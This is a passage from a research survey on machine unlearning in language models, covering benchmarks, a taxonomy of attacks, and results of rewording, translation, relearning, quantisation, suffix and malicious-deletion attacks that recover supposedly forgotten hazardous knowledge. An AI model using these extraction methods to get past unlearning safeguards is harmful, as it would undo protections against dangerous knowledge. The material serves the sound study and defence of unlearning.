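# Comparing attacks and defences on machine unlearning in language models: taxonomy and benchmark design

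## Unlearning in language models and the attacks on it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove particular data or knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. This is harder in a large language model (a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word) than in a database. Training spreads what the model learns across billions of numerical weights, so nobody can look up the weights that hold one person's address and erase them. Most unlearning methods therefore train the model a little further, in a way meant to undo the earlier learning. To test how much of the targeted material can still be recovered, an attacker may reword the question, train the model again on a few related texts, or compare the model with its earlier version.

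### Why make a model forget

Privacy law was the first motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people demand the erasure of their personal data when, for instance, they withdraw consent or a company processed the data unlawfully (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*). Because such requests keep arriving, a developer may have to unlearn more than once. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who request deletion 31 days apart. The developer has 30 days to meet each request, so it must unlearn the first person's data before the second request arrives, then unlearn the second person's data from the already altered model.

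Copyright claims create the same demand on a larger scale. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they trained models on its articles. A court or a settlement could require a developer to remove a whole body of text from a model.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different concern, that models might help people make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users find prompts (jailbreaks) that get round the refusal. If the model no longer has the knowledge, a successful jailbreak cannot extract it. Here the user is the adversary and, unlike in a privacy case, it matters little which document the model learned the dangerous fact from.

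The obvious remedy is to remove the offending data and retrain the model. According to IBM's article *教导大语言模型“遗忘”非必要内容* (roughly, "teaching large language models to forget what they do not need"), this takes months and costs millions of dollars. By contrast, one of IBM's own unlearning runs took 224 seconds and cut a Llama model's toxicity score from 15.4% to 4.8%. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that auditors without access to a company's proprietary training data cannot retrain the model at all.

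### What counts as having forgotten

The forget set, $D_f$, is the data or knowledge that the model should lose, and the retain set, $D_r$, is what it should keep. The original model is the model before unlearning, which still holds the forget set, and the unlearned model is the one the unlearning method produces. The retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set, is the standard for perfect unlearning.

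Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, give the formal version of that standard. Let $T$ be the training procedure, $U$ the unlearning procedure and $D$ the full training data. Training involves chance, so each procedure produces a probability distribution over possible models. For every set $B$ of possible weight settings, the condition is

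$$P[U(T(D), D, D_f) \in B] \le e^{\epsilon}\, P[T(D_r) \in B] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality must hold with the two probabilities swapped. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other, so an observer who holds the finished model can hardly tell which procedure made it. Exact unlearning sets both numbers to zero. Approximate unlearning tolerates small positive values.

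Almost nobody can prove that a large language model meets this condition. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) notes that the methods with guarantees need the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is impractical to compute for models of that size. Practical methods aim to meet the condition without proving that they do, which is why testing matters so much.

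### How the methods work

Most methods minimise a sum of two terms:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ell_f$ is a loss that falls as the model forgets, $\ell_r$ is a loss that rises as the model gets worse on the retain set (usually the ordinary training loss on that set), and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much $\ell_r$ counts. The methods differ mainly in $\ell_f$, and *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) sorts them on that basis into three families: those that push the model's predictions away from the original model's, those that scramble its internal representations, and those that teach it to decline to answer.

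Gradient ascent is the crudest method in the first family. It reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that the model gives to the response $y$ after the prompt $x$, minimising $\ell_f = \mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$ over the forget set. This loss has no lower bound, so it can keep decreasing indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues found that utility (how well the model does everything else) quickly dropped to zero and the output became gibberish. They attribute the collapse to the size of the steps, which do not shrink even after the model has stopped predicting the answer. Gradient difference adds a loss term for the retain set to offset this, minimising $-L(D_f) + L(D_r)$, where $L$ is the ordinary training loss.

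Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' own repair. It treats each forget-set answer as a rejected answer and compares its probability with the one that the original model, $\pi_o$, gave it:

$$\ell_f = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_o(y \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a setting. This loss cannot fall below zero, and its effect on the model weakens as forgetting proceeds. At the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, once an answer's probability has dropped to a billionth of its original value, NPO pushes it down about a fifth as strongly as gradient ascent would. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

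SimNPO drops the original model from the formula. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, objected that NPO demands a similar fall from every text, and so wastes effort on texts that the original model barely knew while doing too little to the ones it had memorised. Their loss replaces the ratio with the answer's own log-probability divided by its length $|y|$:

$$\ell_f = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right)\right].$$

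The second family works on activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. On hazardous text, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from Li and colleagues, pushes one layer's activations $M_\theta(x)$ towards a fixed random direction $u$, scaled by a constant $c$, by minimising $\ell_f = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2$. Later layers then receive noise in place of information about, for example, virology. A retain term keeps the activations on harmless text near their original values. Representation rerouting (RR), introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) to stop harmful output in general, needs no random target. It lowers the cosine similarity between the new and original activations until it reaches zero, when the two are at right angles.

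An even simpler method is to train the model to refuse. The developer pairs each forget-set question with a reply such as "I don't know" and minimises the usual loss on that reply, $\ell_f = \mathbb{E}[-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x)]$.

Ren and colleagues draw a coarser distinction across these families, between methods meant to remove knowledge and methods meant only to suppress it. They class refusal training and RMU as suppression. Gradient ascent and NPO are meant to remove knowledge, but Ren and colleagues review recent findings that many such methods may act like suppression in practice. If so, much of the knowledge is still in the weights, where an attacker could find it.

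### What the main benchmarks contain

Three benchmarks dominate the field, and they set quite different tasks.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can forget invented authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 such authors, and the model must forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. The model learned about these authors only through fine-tuning (further training) on this set, which raised Llama-2-7B's word overlap with the right answers from 0.36 to 0.98. Producing a stand-in for the retrained reference therefore takes little compute, because only the fine-tuning has to be repeated, without the forgotten authors.

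TOFU scores unlearning on forget quality and model utility. The truth ratio is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right one. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the reference, so a high value means the test found no significant difference between them. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and general facts, so one very bad result lowers the whole score sharply. With 2 authors to forget, none of Maini and colleagues' four baseline methods got forget quality above the usual threshold of 0.05. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses TOFU as a test bed.

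MUSE uses real text. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one model on BBC news articles published after the model's release, and another on the Harry Potter books, which were not in its earlier training data. They score unlearning on six criteria. For the person who wants the data removed, they test whether the model can continue a passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether anyone can detect that the text was in the training data. For the company that runs the model, they test whether the model stays useful, whether unlearning works on large forget sets, and whether it works over repeated requests.

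On questions about news articles it had never seen, the retrained reference scored 33.1 out of 100, because some of its answers overlapped with the correct ones by luck or general knowledge. NPO without a retain term scored 0 on these questions, but it also scored 0 on the retain set, so a zero on the forget set can mean that the model is broken.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote them to be close to dangerous knowledge without containing it. The model learned the material in its general training, not from data injected for the benchmark, so retraining a reference model without it would take a lot of compute. Li and colleagues unlearned from related papers and GitHub documents, and used the questions only for scoring. They left chemistry out of the unlearning because they were unsure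 that the benefit was worth the loss of general ability. Unlearning succeeds if accuracy on the questions falls to near 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, with little change on general tests. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. Its average accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but it fell steeply on MMLU's virology and computer security questions.

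Li and colleagues also attacked the unlearned model with an automated search for jailbreak prompts. On the two prompts they tested, the search broke an ordinary model within 50 steps but had not broken the unlearned one after 2,500. They conceded that RMU, which changes only three layers, may hide knowledge more than it deletes it.

### Why the published scores do not line up

*AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a controlled Microsoft Research study in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten information, but altered questions and strategic prompts suggested it had not. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), the researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests. This result shows that passing a standard test is weak evidence of forgetting, but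 not whether this attack is stronger than one tested on another model with another forget set.

Qian and colleagues make this complaint about the whole literature on privacy attacks, where each new attack beats its predecessors under settings that its own inventors chose. Their catalogue of 17 attacks supports the complaint. Nine of them target deep learning models other than language models. Some attackers see only the label that a model outputs, while others have all of its weights. Some try to recover knowledge, and others only to learn whether a given record was in the training data. Because the attacks differ in these ways, their success rates can hardly be compared.

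Defences, too, have been tested on a mix of benchmarks. Fan and colleagues' benchmark study lists twelve unlearning methods with the benchmarks used to test them in earlier work, and the table below condenses that list. Besides TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the benchmarks include Who's Harry Potter (WHP), in which an off-the-shelf model must forget the books, and two collections about harmful requests, PKU-SafeRLHF and Circuit Breakers. NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM, RMU+LAT and TAR are robust unlearning methods, designed so that attacks recover less. ELM, DPO and IDK+AP are related to refusal training.

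| Method | Benchmarks used | Attacks on the weights | Attacks through the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | PKU-SafeRLHF | none | none |
| NPO | TOFU | none | none |
| SimNPO | WMDP, TOFU, MUSE | TOFU | none |
| NPO+SAM | WMDP, MUSE | WMDP, MUSE | WMDP |
| NPO+IRM | WMDP, MUSE | WMDP, MUSE | none |
| RMU | WMDP | none | WMDP |
| RR | Circuit Breakers | none | Circuit Breakers |
| RMU+LAT | WMDP, WHP | WMDP | WHP |
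| TAR | WMDP | WMDP | none |
| ELM | WMDP, WHP | none | WMDP |
| DPO | TOFU | none | none |
| IDK+AP | TOFU | none | none |

No benchmark covers more than seven of the twelve methods. NPO and RMU, probably the two most familiar, have no benchmark in common, and gradient difference and RR share none with any other method. Four methods have no attack results. Only NPO+SAM was tested against both kinds of attack on the same benchmark.

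Implementations of a method can differ even when they share its name. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) found that researchers had implemented NPO with one formula for TOFU and another for MUSE. They built a common software framework to prevent such inconsistencies, compared eight methods in it and ranked SimNPO first, with reservations about the ranking procedure. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that SimNPO often moves a model far from its original state and badly damages utility, even with a retain term. Both findings may well be right for different models, data and settings, but a developer choosing a method cannot tell from the two papers which applies to its own case.

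A comparison that could settle such questions has to go through several steps, and the order matters, because each choice limits the next.

1. Sort the attacks by the situation in which they arise, the data at stake, and what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can spend.
2. Pick attacks from every group that matters to the model's owner. A set made up only of clever prompts would flatter a method whose weakness is further training.
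3. Pick the defences, plain methods as well as robust ones.
4. Pick the measures before seeing any results. Fan and colleagues' benchmark study found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success compared with free-form answers.
5. Equalise the conditions, so that every attack meets the same original model, the same forget set and the same budget.
6. Fill in the grid and read it. Each cell holds one combination of scenario, data nature and threat model, and a method's result in one cell does not carry over to the next without a test there.

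## Sorting attacks by scenario, data and threat model

Anyone with an account can attack an unlearned model by rewording a question. A relearning attack trains the model further on material from the forget set or close to it, so the attacker needs suitable text, computing time and access to either the weights or a fine-tuning service. Both attacks may recover the same fact, and a paper may report both as a rise in the same accuracy score. Whether the two scores belong in one ranking depends on which attacker the developer is worried about. Researchers have proposed several ways of sorting attacks on unlearning, each for its own purpose.

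### The taxonomies so far

The most detailed one for privacy belongs to PrivUB, the benchmark by Qian and colleagues, who place each attack on six axes.

| Axis | Values |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability type | membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data), data reconstruction (rebuilding the record), knowledge leakage (getting removed knowledge out again) |
| Victim data | forget set, retain set |
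| Victim model | original and unlearned models together, unlearned model alone, fine-tuned version of the unlearned model |
| Attacking tool | difference between the two models, malicious choice of what to delete, changes to the unlearned model, changes to the input |
| Threat model | access to the model, auxiliary data, knowledge of the model's architecture |
| Architecture | large language model, other deep learning model |

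Vulnerability type is the most useful axis because it determines how an attack is scored. Qian and colleagues score membership inference by how often the attacker guesses right, reconstruction by how closely the rebuilt record resembles the real one, and knowledge leakage mostly by accuracy or word overlap. Averaging these scores would not be meaningful. The other axes (victim data, victim model and tool) add less than they seem to. Together, the four axes allow 72 combinations (3 × 2 × 3 × 4), but the 17 attacks in the catalogue fall into just five, and the tool determines both the victim data and the victim model. PrivUB covers only privacy, so it has no category for someone who requests a deletion in order to damage the model.

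*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) is organised around a service that deletes data on request. It classifies attackers by role (contributing training data, requesting deletions or using the model), goal, knowledge and phase (training, unlearning or afterwards). It divides attacks mainly into information leakage and malicious unlearning, with a third category for others, such as attacks that slow unlearning down. Within malicious unlearning, it separates direct attacks, which need no preparation before the request, from preconditioned attacks, in which the attacker planted data before training. Providers need this distinction because they can catch direct attacks by checking whether the data in the request were in the training set, but preconditioned attacks pass that check. The survey is less helpful for open models, because none of its three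 roles describes a person who downloads the weights and trains them further.

*A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses a coarser division, between attacks that steal information and attacks that break the model. This still separates two opposite goals, making the model reveal more than it should and making it work worse than it should.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) groups attacks by the harm they do. Some deletions activate a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker planted earlier. Others make the model misbehave in a way that the attacker controls, and a third group leaks private data. The paper places its own attack, the proxy unlearning attack, outside all three groups. The attacker picks a target, such as a brand or a medical concept, and finds entities that the model represents in much the same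 way and that anyone may legitimately ask the provider to delete. When the provider deletes those entities at the attacker's request, the model's knowledge of the target decays too, although the attacker never named it.

By harm alone, this attack would seem to belong with the others that cause controlled misbehaviour, but it is listed separately because the attacker needs neither poisoned training data nor a comparison of model versions. The grouping therefore classifies attacks partly by the harm they cause and partly by the means they require. It also leaves out rewording and relearning. A provider could still use the grouping as a list of what can go wrong when it honours an unlearning request.

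For attacks that try to extract knowledge from a single model, the most convenient division comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). It separates input-space attacks, which search for prompts without changing the model, from tampering attacks, which change the model's weights or activations. Che and colleagues ran five input-space attacks and six tampering attacks. Developers can use the division to see which attacks are relevant to them, since only input-space attacks apply directly if no outsider can access the weights. The division does not cover attacks that compare two versions of a model or that involve requesting a deletion.

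Finally, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, sort attacks by the kind of data, and pair each kind with the access an attacker needs and the depth of forgetting that would stop the attack. For copyrighted text, they assume an attacker who only sends prompts, so the model only has to stop reproducing the text. For hazardous knowledge, they assume attackers who may hold the weights, so the model must truly forget it, and they find no method that reliably achieves this. Using the kind of data to decide how deep the forgetting must be is sensible. Tying each kind to one kind of access is less so, because access depends mainly on how the developer releases the model, and a private address can be in either an open-weight or a hosted model.

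### Three tests and three axes

None of these taxonomies covers everything a comparison needs, but their gaps suggest three requirements for an axis. Two people who read the same description of an attack should give it the same value. Every attack should have a value. A change of value should change which results can be compared. The division into input-space and tampering attacks fails the second requirement because it leaves some attacks without a value. PrivUB's victim-model axis fails the third because it adds nothing to a comparison once the tool is known.

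Papers use the labels black-box, grey-box and white-box very inconsistently. *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes relearning as a black-box attack, Shankar and colleagues list it among the grey-box attacks, and *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) treats it as white-box. Grey-box is the least consistent label. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024), a grey-box attacker is a user who sends prompts and sees replies or the model's raw scores for each word. For Liu, Ye and colleagues, it is someone who has some, but not all, of the architecture, parameters, algorithms and data. Someone who has downloaded the weights but not the training data is therefore a grey-box attacker by their definition, but a white-box attacker by that of Shankar and colleagues. It is safer to state what the attacker has than to use these labels.

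The scheme that follows has three axes: scenario, data nature and threat model.

**Scenario** is the situation in which the attack arises. Four questions, taken in order, settle it, and the first "yes" decides.

1. Does the attacker submit or steer a deletion request? Then the scenario is *requesting a deletion*.
2. Does the attacker compare the unlearned model with another version of it? Then it is *comparing two versions*.
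3. Does the attacker inspect or change the unlearned model's weights or activations, on a private copy or through a fine-tuning service? Then it is *holding the weights*.
4. If none of these applies, it is *querying a hosted model*.

The order matters because attackers combine methods. Someone who requests a malicious deletion usually queries the model too, so without a set order, one reader would classify the attack under requests and another under queries.

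One of the three parts of **data nature** is the kind of data, which determines what counts as a successful attack. A paraphrase is enough to leak a hazardous procedure, but a copyright claim usually depends on near-verbatim text. For a medical record, merely revealing that it was in the training data may be harmful. The list of kinds should include ordinary knowledge as well as private records, copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge, because the proxy attack damages ordinary knowledge.

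The second part is whether the developer wants the data forgotten or kept. Most evaluations look for leaks only in the forget set, so they would miss leaks of data meant to be kept. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that two leading unlearning algorithms increased the privacy leakage of more than half of the training examples that nobody had asked to delete.

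The third part is whether the model learned the data in pretraining or in later fine-tuning. This determines whether the developer can feasibly train a stand-in for the retrained reference, as with TOFU, and whether the developer knows which texts taught the model the fact. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish three degrees of certainty about whether the model saw particular texts. TOFU's forget set consists of texts that the model certainly saw. WMDP and Who's Harry Potter name material that may or may not have been in the training data. RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people, gives only the name to forget and supplies no original texts, so "relearning on a tenth of the forget set", which is precise for TOFU, has hardly any meaning for RWKU.

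The **threat model** states the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. The goals come from the vulnerability types in PrivUB, plus damage to the model. Knowledge can be graded using the three levels in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2024): the attacker has the exact test questions, knows only the subject that the model should have forgotten, or does not know even that. For each level, the paper optimises a suffix, a string of tokens that makes the model answer when appended to a question. The attack weakened as the attacker knew less.

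The attacker's access needs to be described in a full phrase, such as "weights of the unlearned model" or "word probabilities from both versions". The attacker's resources include queries, training examples, training steps and computing time, and can also include the effort put into each record. Hayes and colleagues distinguish membership attacks that apply one decision rule to every record from those that build a separate rule for each record, and found the second kind much stronger. An unlearning method may therefore look private against the first kind but not against the second.

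| Axis | Part | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | | querying a hosted model; holding the weights; comparing two versions; requesting a deletion |
| Data nature | Kind | private record; copyrighted text; hazardous knowledge; ordinary knowledge |
| | Status | forget set; retain set |
| | How the model learned it | general training; later fine-tuning |
| Threat model | Wants | recover knowledge; detect membership; rebuild a record; damage the model |
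| | Knows | exact test questions; subject only; neither |
| | Can access | text, word probabilities or weights, always with the name of the model and the stage |
| | Can spend | queries, examples, training steps, computing time |

Scenario and access overlap, since anyone who holds the weights can also read the model's output probabilities. Access describes an attack in more detail, but scenario still deserves its own axis because developers largely control it, by choosing whether to release weights, keep old versions online or accept deletion requests from strangers.

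Scenario and data nature alone make 64 combinations (4 × 4 × 2 × 2), before adding the threat model. Many of them make little sense. For example, an attacker who wants hazardous knowledge and can still query the original model has no need to compare it with the unlearned version, because the attacker can get the answer from the original. Comparing versions may be worthwhile when the target is a private record, since the differences can show which record someone wanted removed.

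### Five attacks as a worked example

The table classifies five attacks, each in one concrete version. Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits, here 4, to save memory.

| Attack | Scenario | Data nature | Wants | Knows and can access | Spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased questions | querying a hosted model | hazardous knowledge; forget set; general training | recover knowledge | the subject; text output of the unlearned model | a few queries per question |
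| Relearning on part of the forget set | holding the weights | hazardous knowledge; forget set; general training | recover knowledge | some forget-set texts; weights of the unlearned model | a short training run |
| 4-bit quantisation | holding the weights | hazardous knowledge; forget set; general training | recover knowledge | no texts; weights of the unlearned model | one conversion, no training |
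| Reconstruction from two versions | comparing two versions | private record; forget set; later fine-tuning | rebuild a record | weights of the original and unlearned models | an optimisation run |
| Malicious deletion request (proxy attack) | requesting a deletion | ordinary knowledge; retain set; general training | damage the model's knowledge of one target | the right to request deletions; weights of the original model, or a related model to study | one or more requests |

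Relearning and quantisation attacks differ only in the attacker's knowledge and resources. One chart can show how much unlearned knowledge each recovers, provided it also shows that relearning used texts from the forget set and quantisation used none. If quantisation recovers nearly as much as relearning, it is the more worrying result.

Paraphrasing attacks can be tested with the same questions and score as those two, but they belong to a different scenario. A company that serves its model only through a website, with no fine-tuning service, should look at the paraphrasing result first, while one that publishes its weights needs the results for all three attacks.

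Reconstruction cannot go on that chart, because its score measures how closely a rebuilt text resembles the deleted one. "Recovery", the rise in forget-set knowledge that an attack causes, does not apply to the malicious request, because that attacker succeeds when a score on retained knowledge falls.

The last row covers only one kind of malicious request. In the over-unlearning attack that *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes, the attacker submits data crafted so that unlearning it also removes the model's ability to do a different task. *FIT to Forget* considers an attacker who sends so many requests in a short time that the repeated updates wreck the model. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proposes requests that manipulate both a model's written reasoning and its final answer. These attacks share a scenario but differ in the attacker's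 goal: broad damage, damage to one target or control over an answer. A defence that stops a rapid series of requests might not stop a single well-chosen one.

### Where classification goes wrong

PrivUB's table misstates the model access needed for the input-only attacks in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024). It lists "model weights" for all eight knowledge-leakage entries, including the four that change only the input. That is fair for two of the four, which use the model's gradients to perturb images. But Doshi and Stickland put five answered questions before the real one, reworded the question or translated it, and they chose these tests because they work on a model that outsiders can only query. (They also fine-tuned the model on unrelated web text, which does require weights or a fine-tuning service, but PrivUB lists that attack separately.) A developer who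 searched the table for knowledge-leakage attacks on a hosted model would find none and might assume the model was safe.

The fourth entry, for Yuan and colleagues, is half right. Optimising a suffix requires a model's weights, but not necessarily the unlearned model's. In one version of the attack, they optimised the suffix on the unlearned model. In another, they optimised it on the original model and sent only the finished suffix to the unlearned one. The second version worked nearly as well, and their headline figure, recovery on 55.2% of the questions, is for an attacker without the unlearned model's weights. By the four questions above, the first version falls under holding the weights and the second under querying a hosted model, with "weights of the original model" listed under access.

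The second version is also odd, because an attacker who holds the original model could just query it. The result is still useful as a hint that suffixes transfer between closely related models. A realistic attacker would then prepare the suffix on a public model closely related to the hosted target. Li, Zhu and colleagues make a similar assumption for the black-box version of their proxy attack, in which the attacker studies a surrogate model from the same family.

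Two other entries in PrivUB's table could mislead a hurried reader. The table lists quantisation under "fine-tuned model", though rounding the weights involves no training. It also marks the relearning attack "No" for auxiliary data, though the attack trains on part of the forget set. Qian and colleagues seem to reserve "auxiliary" for data that the attacker uses to train imitation models. That would make the "No" consistent, but a reader could still take it to mean that relearning needs no data.

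Sorting papers instead of attacks causes a different problem, because one paper can describe several attacks. Liu, Ye and colleagues give most papers a single row, and some rows have ticks under both white-box and black-box. One of these papers attacks text models. An attacker with the model's weights from before and after unlearning can reconstruct deleted text, while an attacker limited to queries can learn only whether a text was among the deleted data. These attacks have different goals and require different access, so they need separate rows.

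Providers quantise models to save memory. If they do so after unlearning, ordinary users may be able to access the removed knowledge again, with no attacker involved. The scenario is then querying a hosted model, and the record should state that the tested model is quantised. Quantisation therefore appears in two places in the grid, because the remedies differ. A provider can test its own quantised model before release, but it cannot stop someone else from quantising a downloaded copy.

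### Declared threat models or every available attack

Sorting the attacks leaves open which of them a method ought to face, and here researchers disagree.

Thaker and colleagues complain that most unlearning papers never state a threat model, and want every paper to declare one. As a starting point they suggest four properties:

- **Queries:** whether the attacker may send arbitrary strings, only natural questions chosen to be as awkward as possible, or only the questions that an innocent user would ask.
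- **Weights:** whether the attacker can download and fine-tune the model or must go through an interface.
- **Interface:** whether it returns the full set of word scores or only text, and whether it limits the number of queries.
- **Time:** whether the attacker keeps access to earlier versions.

They argue that it is unfair to compare methods built for different threat models. A method that withstands arbitrary suffixes may reasonably lose more utility than one meant for honest-but-curious users. In a ranking that ignores this difference, the first can score worse for its lost utility, or the second for failing against attacks it was not designed to resist. They therefore object to running every algorithm against the "kitchen sink" of attacks and measures, which they say MUSE and other works recommend.

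They also distinguish unlearning from censorship. They define unlearning as removing the influence of particular training data, and censorship as keeping a model silent on a topic, whether or not the topic was in the training data. Their keyword filter for TOFU, which they built to show how a benchmark can reward solutions tailored to its test questions, also illustrates the difference. The filter searches each question and answer for the names of the authors to be forgotten, and replaces the output with a refusal if it finds one. It blocked at least 99.7% of the forget-set questions and none of the retain-set questions, even though the model behind it had forgotten nothing.

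The distinction is sound, but it would class much of the work on WMDP as censorship, because the WMDP forget set covers hazardous material that may or may not have been in the training data. Excluding that work would remove a large part of the evidence on relearning and tampering. It is better to keep it and record on the data axis that no retrained reference model exists, so that readers don't take a low WMDP score as proof that the model matches one trained without the material.

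A test can reveal flaws in an unlearning method even under a very weak declared threat model. Thaker and colleagues assumed only harmless users asking ordinary English questions on the benchmark's own topics. They replaced one wrong option in harmless multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2", which should not affect anyone who knows the answer. The overall accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU dropped by 28%, while the original model's accuracy generally rose. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) likewise limits its attacker to plain questions in various formats, and reports that unlearning methods still struggle.

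Authors can also declare a threat model that suits them. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) assumes that the provider takes the original model offline as soon as the unlearned one is ready, so an attacker cannot compare the two. *Dual-Space Smoothness* assumes that the attacker can download the unlearned model but not the original. Both assumptions are reasonable if the developer never released the original, but they fail if the public has already downloaded it, because nobody can recall those copies. Thaker and colleagues warn that a threat model has to match reality, and note that restricting access to weights may be more realistic than restricting what people ask.

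Che and colleagues argue for the opposite policy, which is to test even a hosted model with tampering attacks that its users could not carry out. They compare this to designing a building to carry several times its expected load. Searching for harmful prompts gives only a lower bound on how bad the worst case is, and the search can't be exhaustive because there are more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Developers also misjudge which attacks their models will face. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's reported safety testing before it released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering.

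Che and colleagues found that in 64 of 65 unlearned models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much unlearned knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. If that holds generally, a tester can use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might recover. However, all 65 models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that prompts and tampering may work through different mechanisms. The comparison with buildings is weakest here, because overloading a beam applies more of the same load, while fine-tuning is a different kind of attack from a prompt.

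Testing against attacks that a deployed model is unlikely to face can also lead to a bad choice. In the same experiments, TAR withstood tampering far better than the other seven methods. The best tampering attack raised its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to only 36%, against 57% to 71% for the others. But TAR's models often struggled to write fluently. On a combined score for forgetting and utility, where 1 is ideal and 0 is the original model, TAR got 0.09 and representation rerouting got 0.96. A company that serves its model only through a website would choose TAR if it ranked methods by resistance to tampering, and would end up with a much less useful model.

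Hayes and colleagues take a position between the two. They want more formal threat models, as Thaker and colleagues do, but they point out that the failure of a weak attack is little evidence that unlearning succeeded. Their own attacker knows the training algorithm, the unlearning algorithm and the distribution the data came from. So a declared threat model should define the attacker, and the tester should then use the best attack available to that attacker.

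For a comparison of many methods, that suggests running every attack on every method wherever the budget allows, and recording the threat model that each method's designers declared. An attack that succeeds within that threat model counts against the method, while one that succeeds outside it is a warning for developers whose circumstances may change. For example, if relearning undoes the unlearning of a hosted model, someone who obtained leaked weights could recover the removed knowledge.

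## Attacks that only query the unlearned model

Any user can send a model prompts and read its replies, so these attacks matter for both hosted and published models. The simplest attacks only reword a question. Others repeat the question a hundred times, and the most elaborate add a string of tokens found by an algorithm, which usually requires a copy of some model's weights.

### Rewording, translation and worked examples

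An attacker needs no inside knowledge of the model to turn a question into a poem, translate it into Farsi or put five answered questions before it. Doshi and Stickland tried about forty such changes on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B after unlearning each model with RMU or with LLMU, a gradient-ascent method with a term that keeps the model close to the original on other text. The five answered questions came from subjects such as jurisprudence, so they were very unlikely to reveal an answer about biology and mainly showed the model the expected format, a question followed by a letter.

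The table gives some of the results as percentages. The last column counts only the questions that the unlearned model answered at all.

| Model and method | WMDP subject | Original model | Unlearned, plain question | Unlearned, best change | Correct when it answered (plain → best change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU | cybersecurity | 46.6 | 1.0 | 17.8 (Farsi) | 51.4 → 46.8 |
| Llama, LLMU | biology | 71.0 | 3.0 | 37.4 (Hindi) | 59.4 → 48.6 |
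| Llama, RMU | biology | 71.0 | 10.8 | 21.3 (mathematics examples) | 29.6 → 30.4 |
| Zephyr, RMU | biology | 66.3 | 14.6 | 29.3 (Hindi) | 39.1 → 32.1 |
| Zephyr, LLMU | cybersecurity | 42.0 | 14.3 | 14.3 (none helped) | 64.2 → 64.2 |

Doshi and Stickland's headline figure, a rise of 1750%, comes from the first row. It sounds dramatic, but 17.8% is still below the 25% that guessing would give. The last column is more revealing. If the model scored 1.0% overall and was right 51.4% of the time when it answered, it must have answered only about 2% of the questions. In Farsi it answered about 38%, and was right about as often as the original model. Translation seems to have made the model willing to answer, and much of the knowledge was still there when it did. (The questions it chose to answer may have been the easy ones, so the match with the original model could flatter it.)

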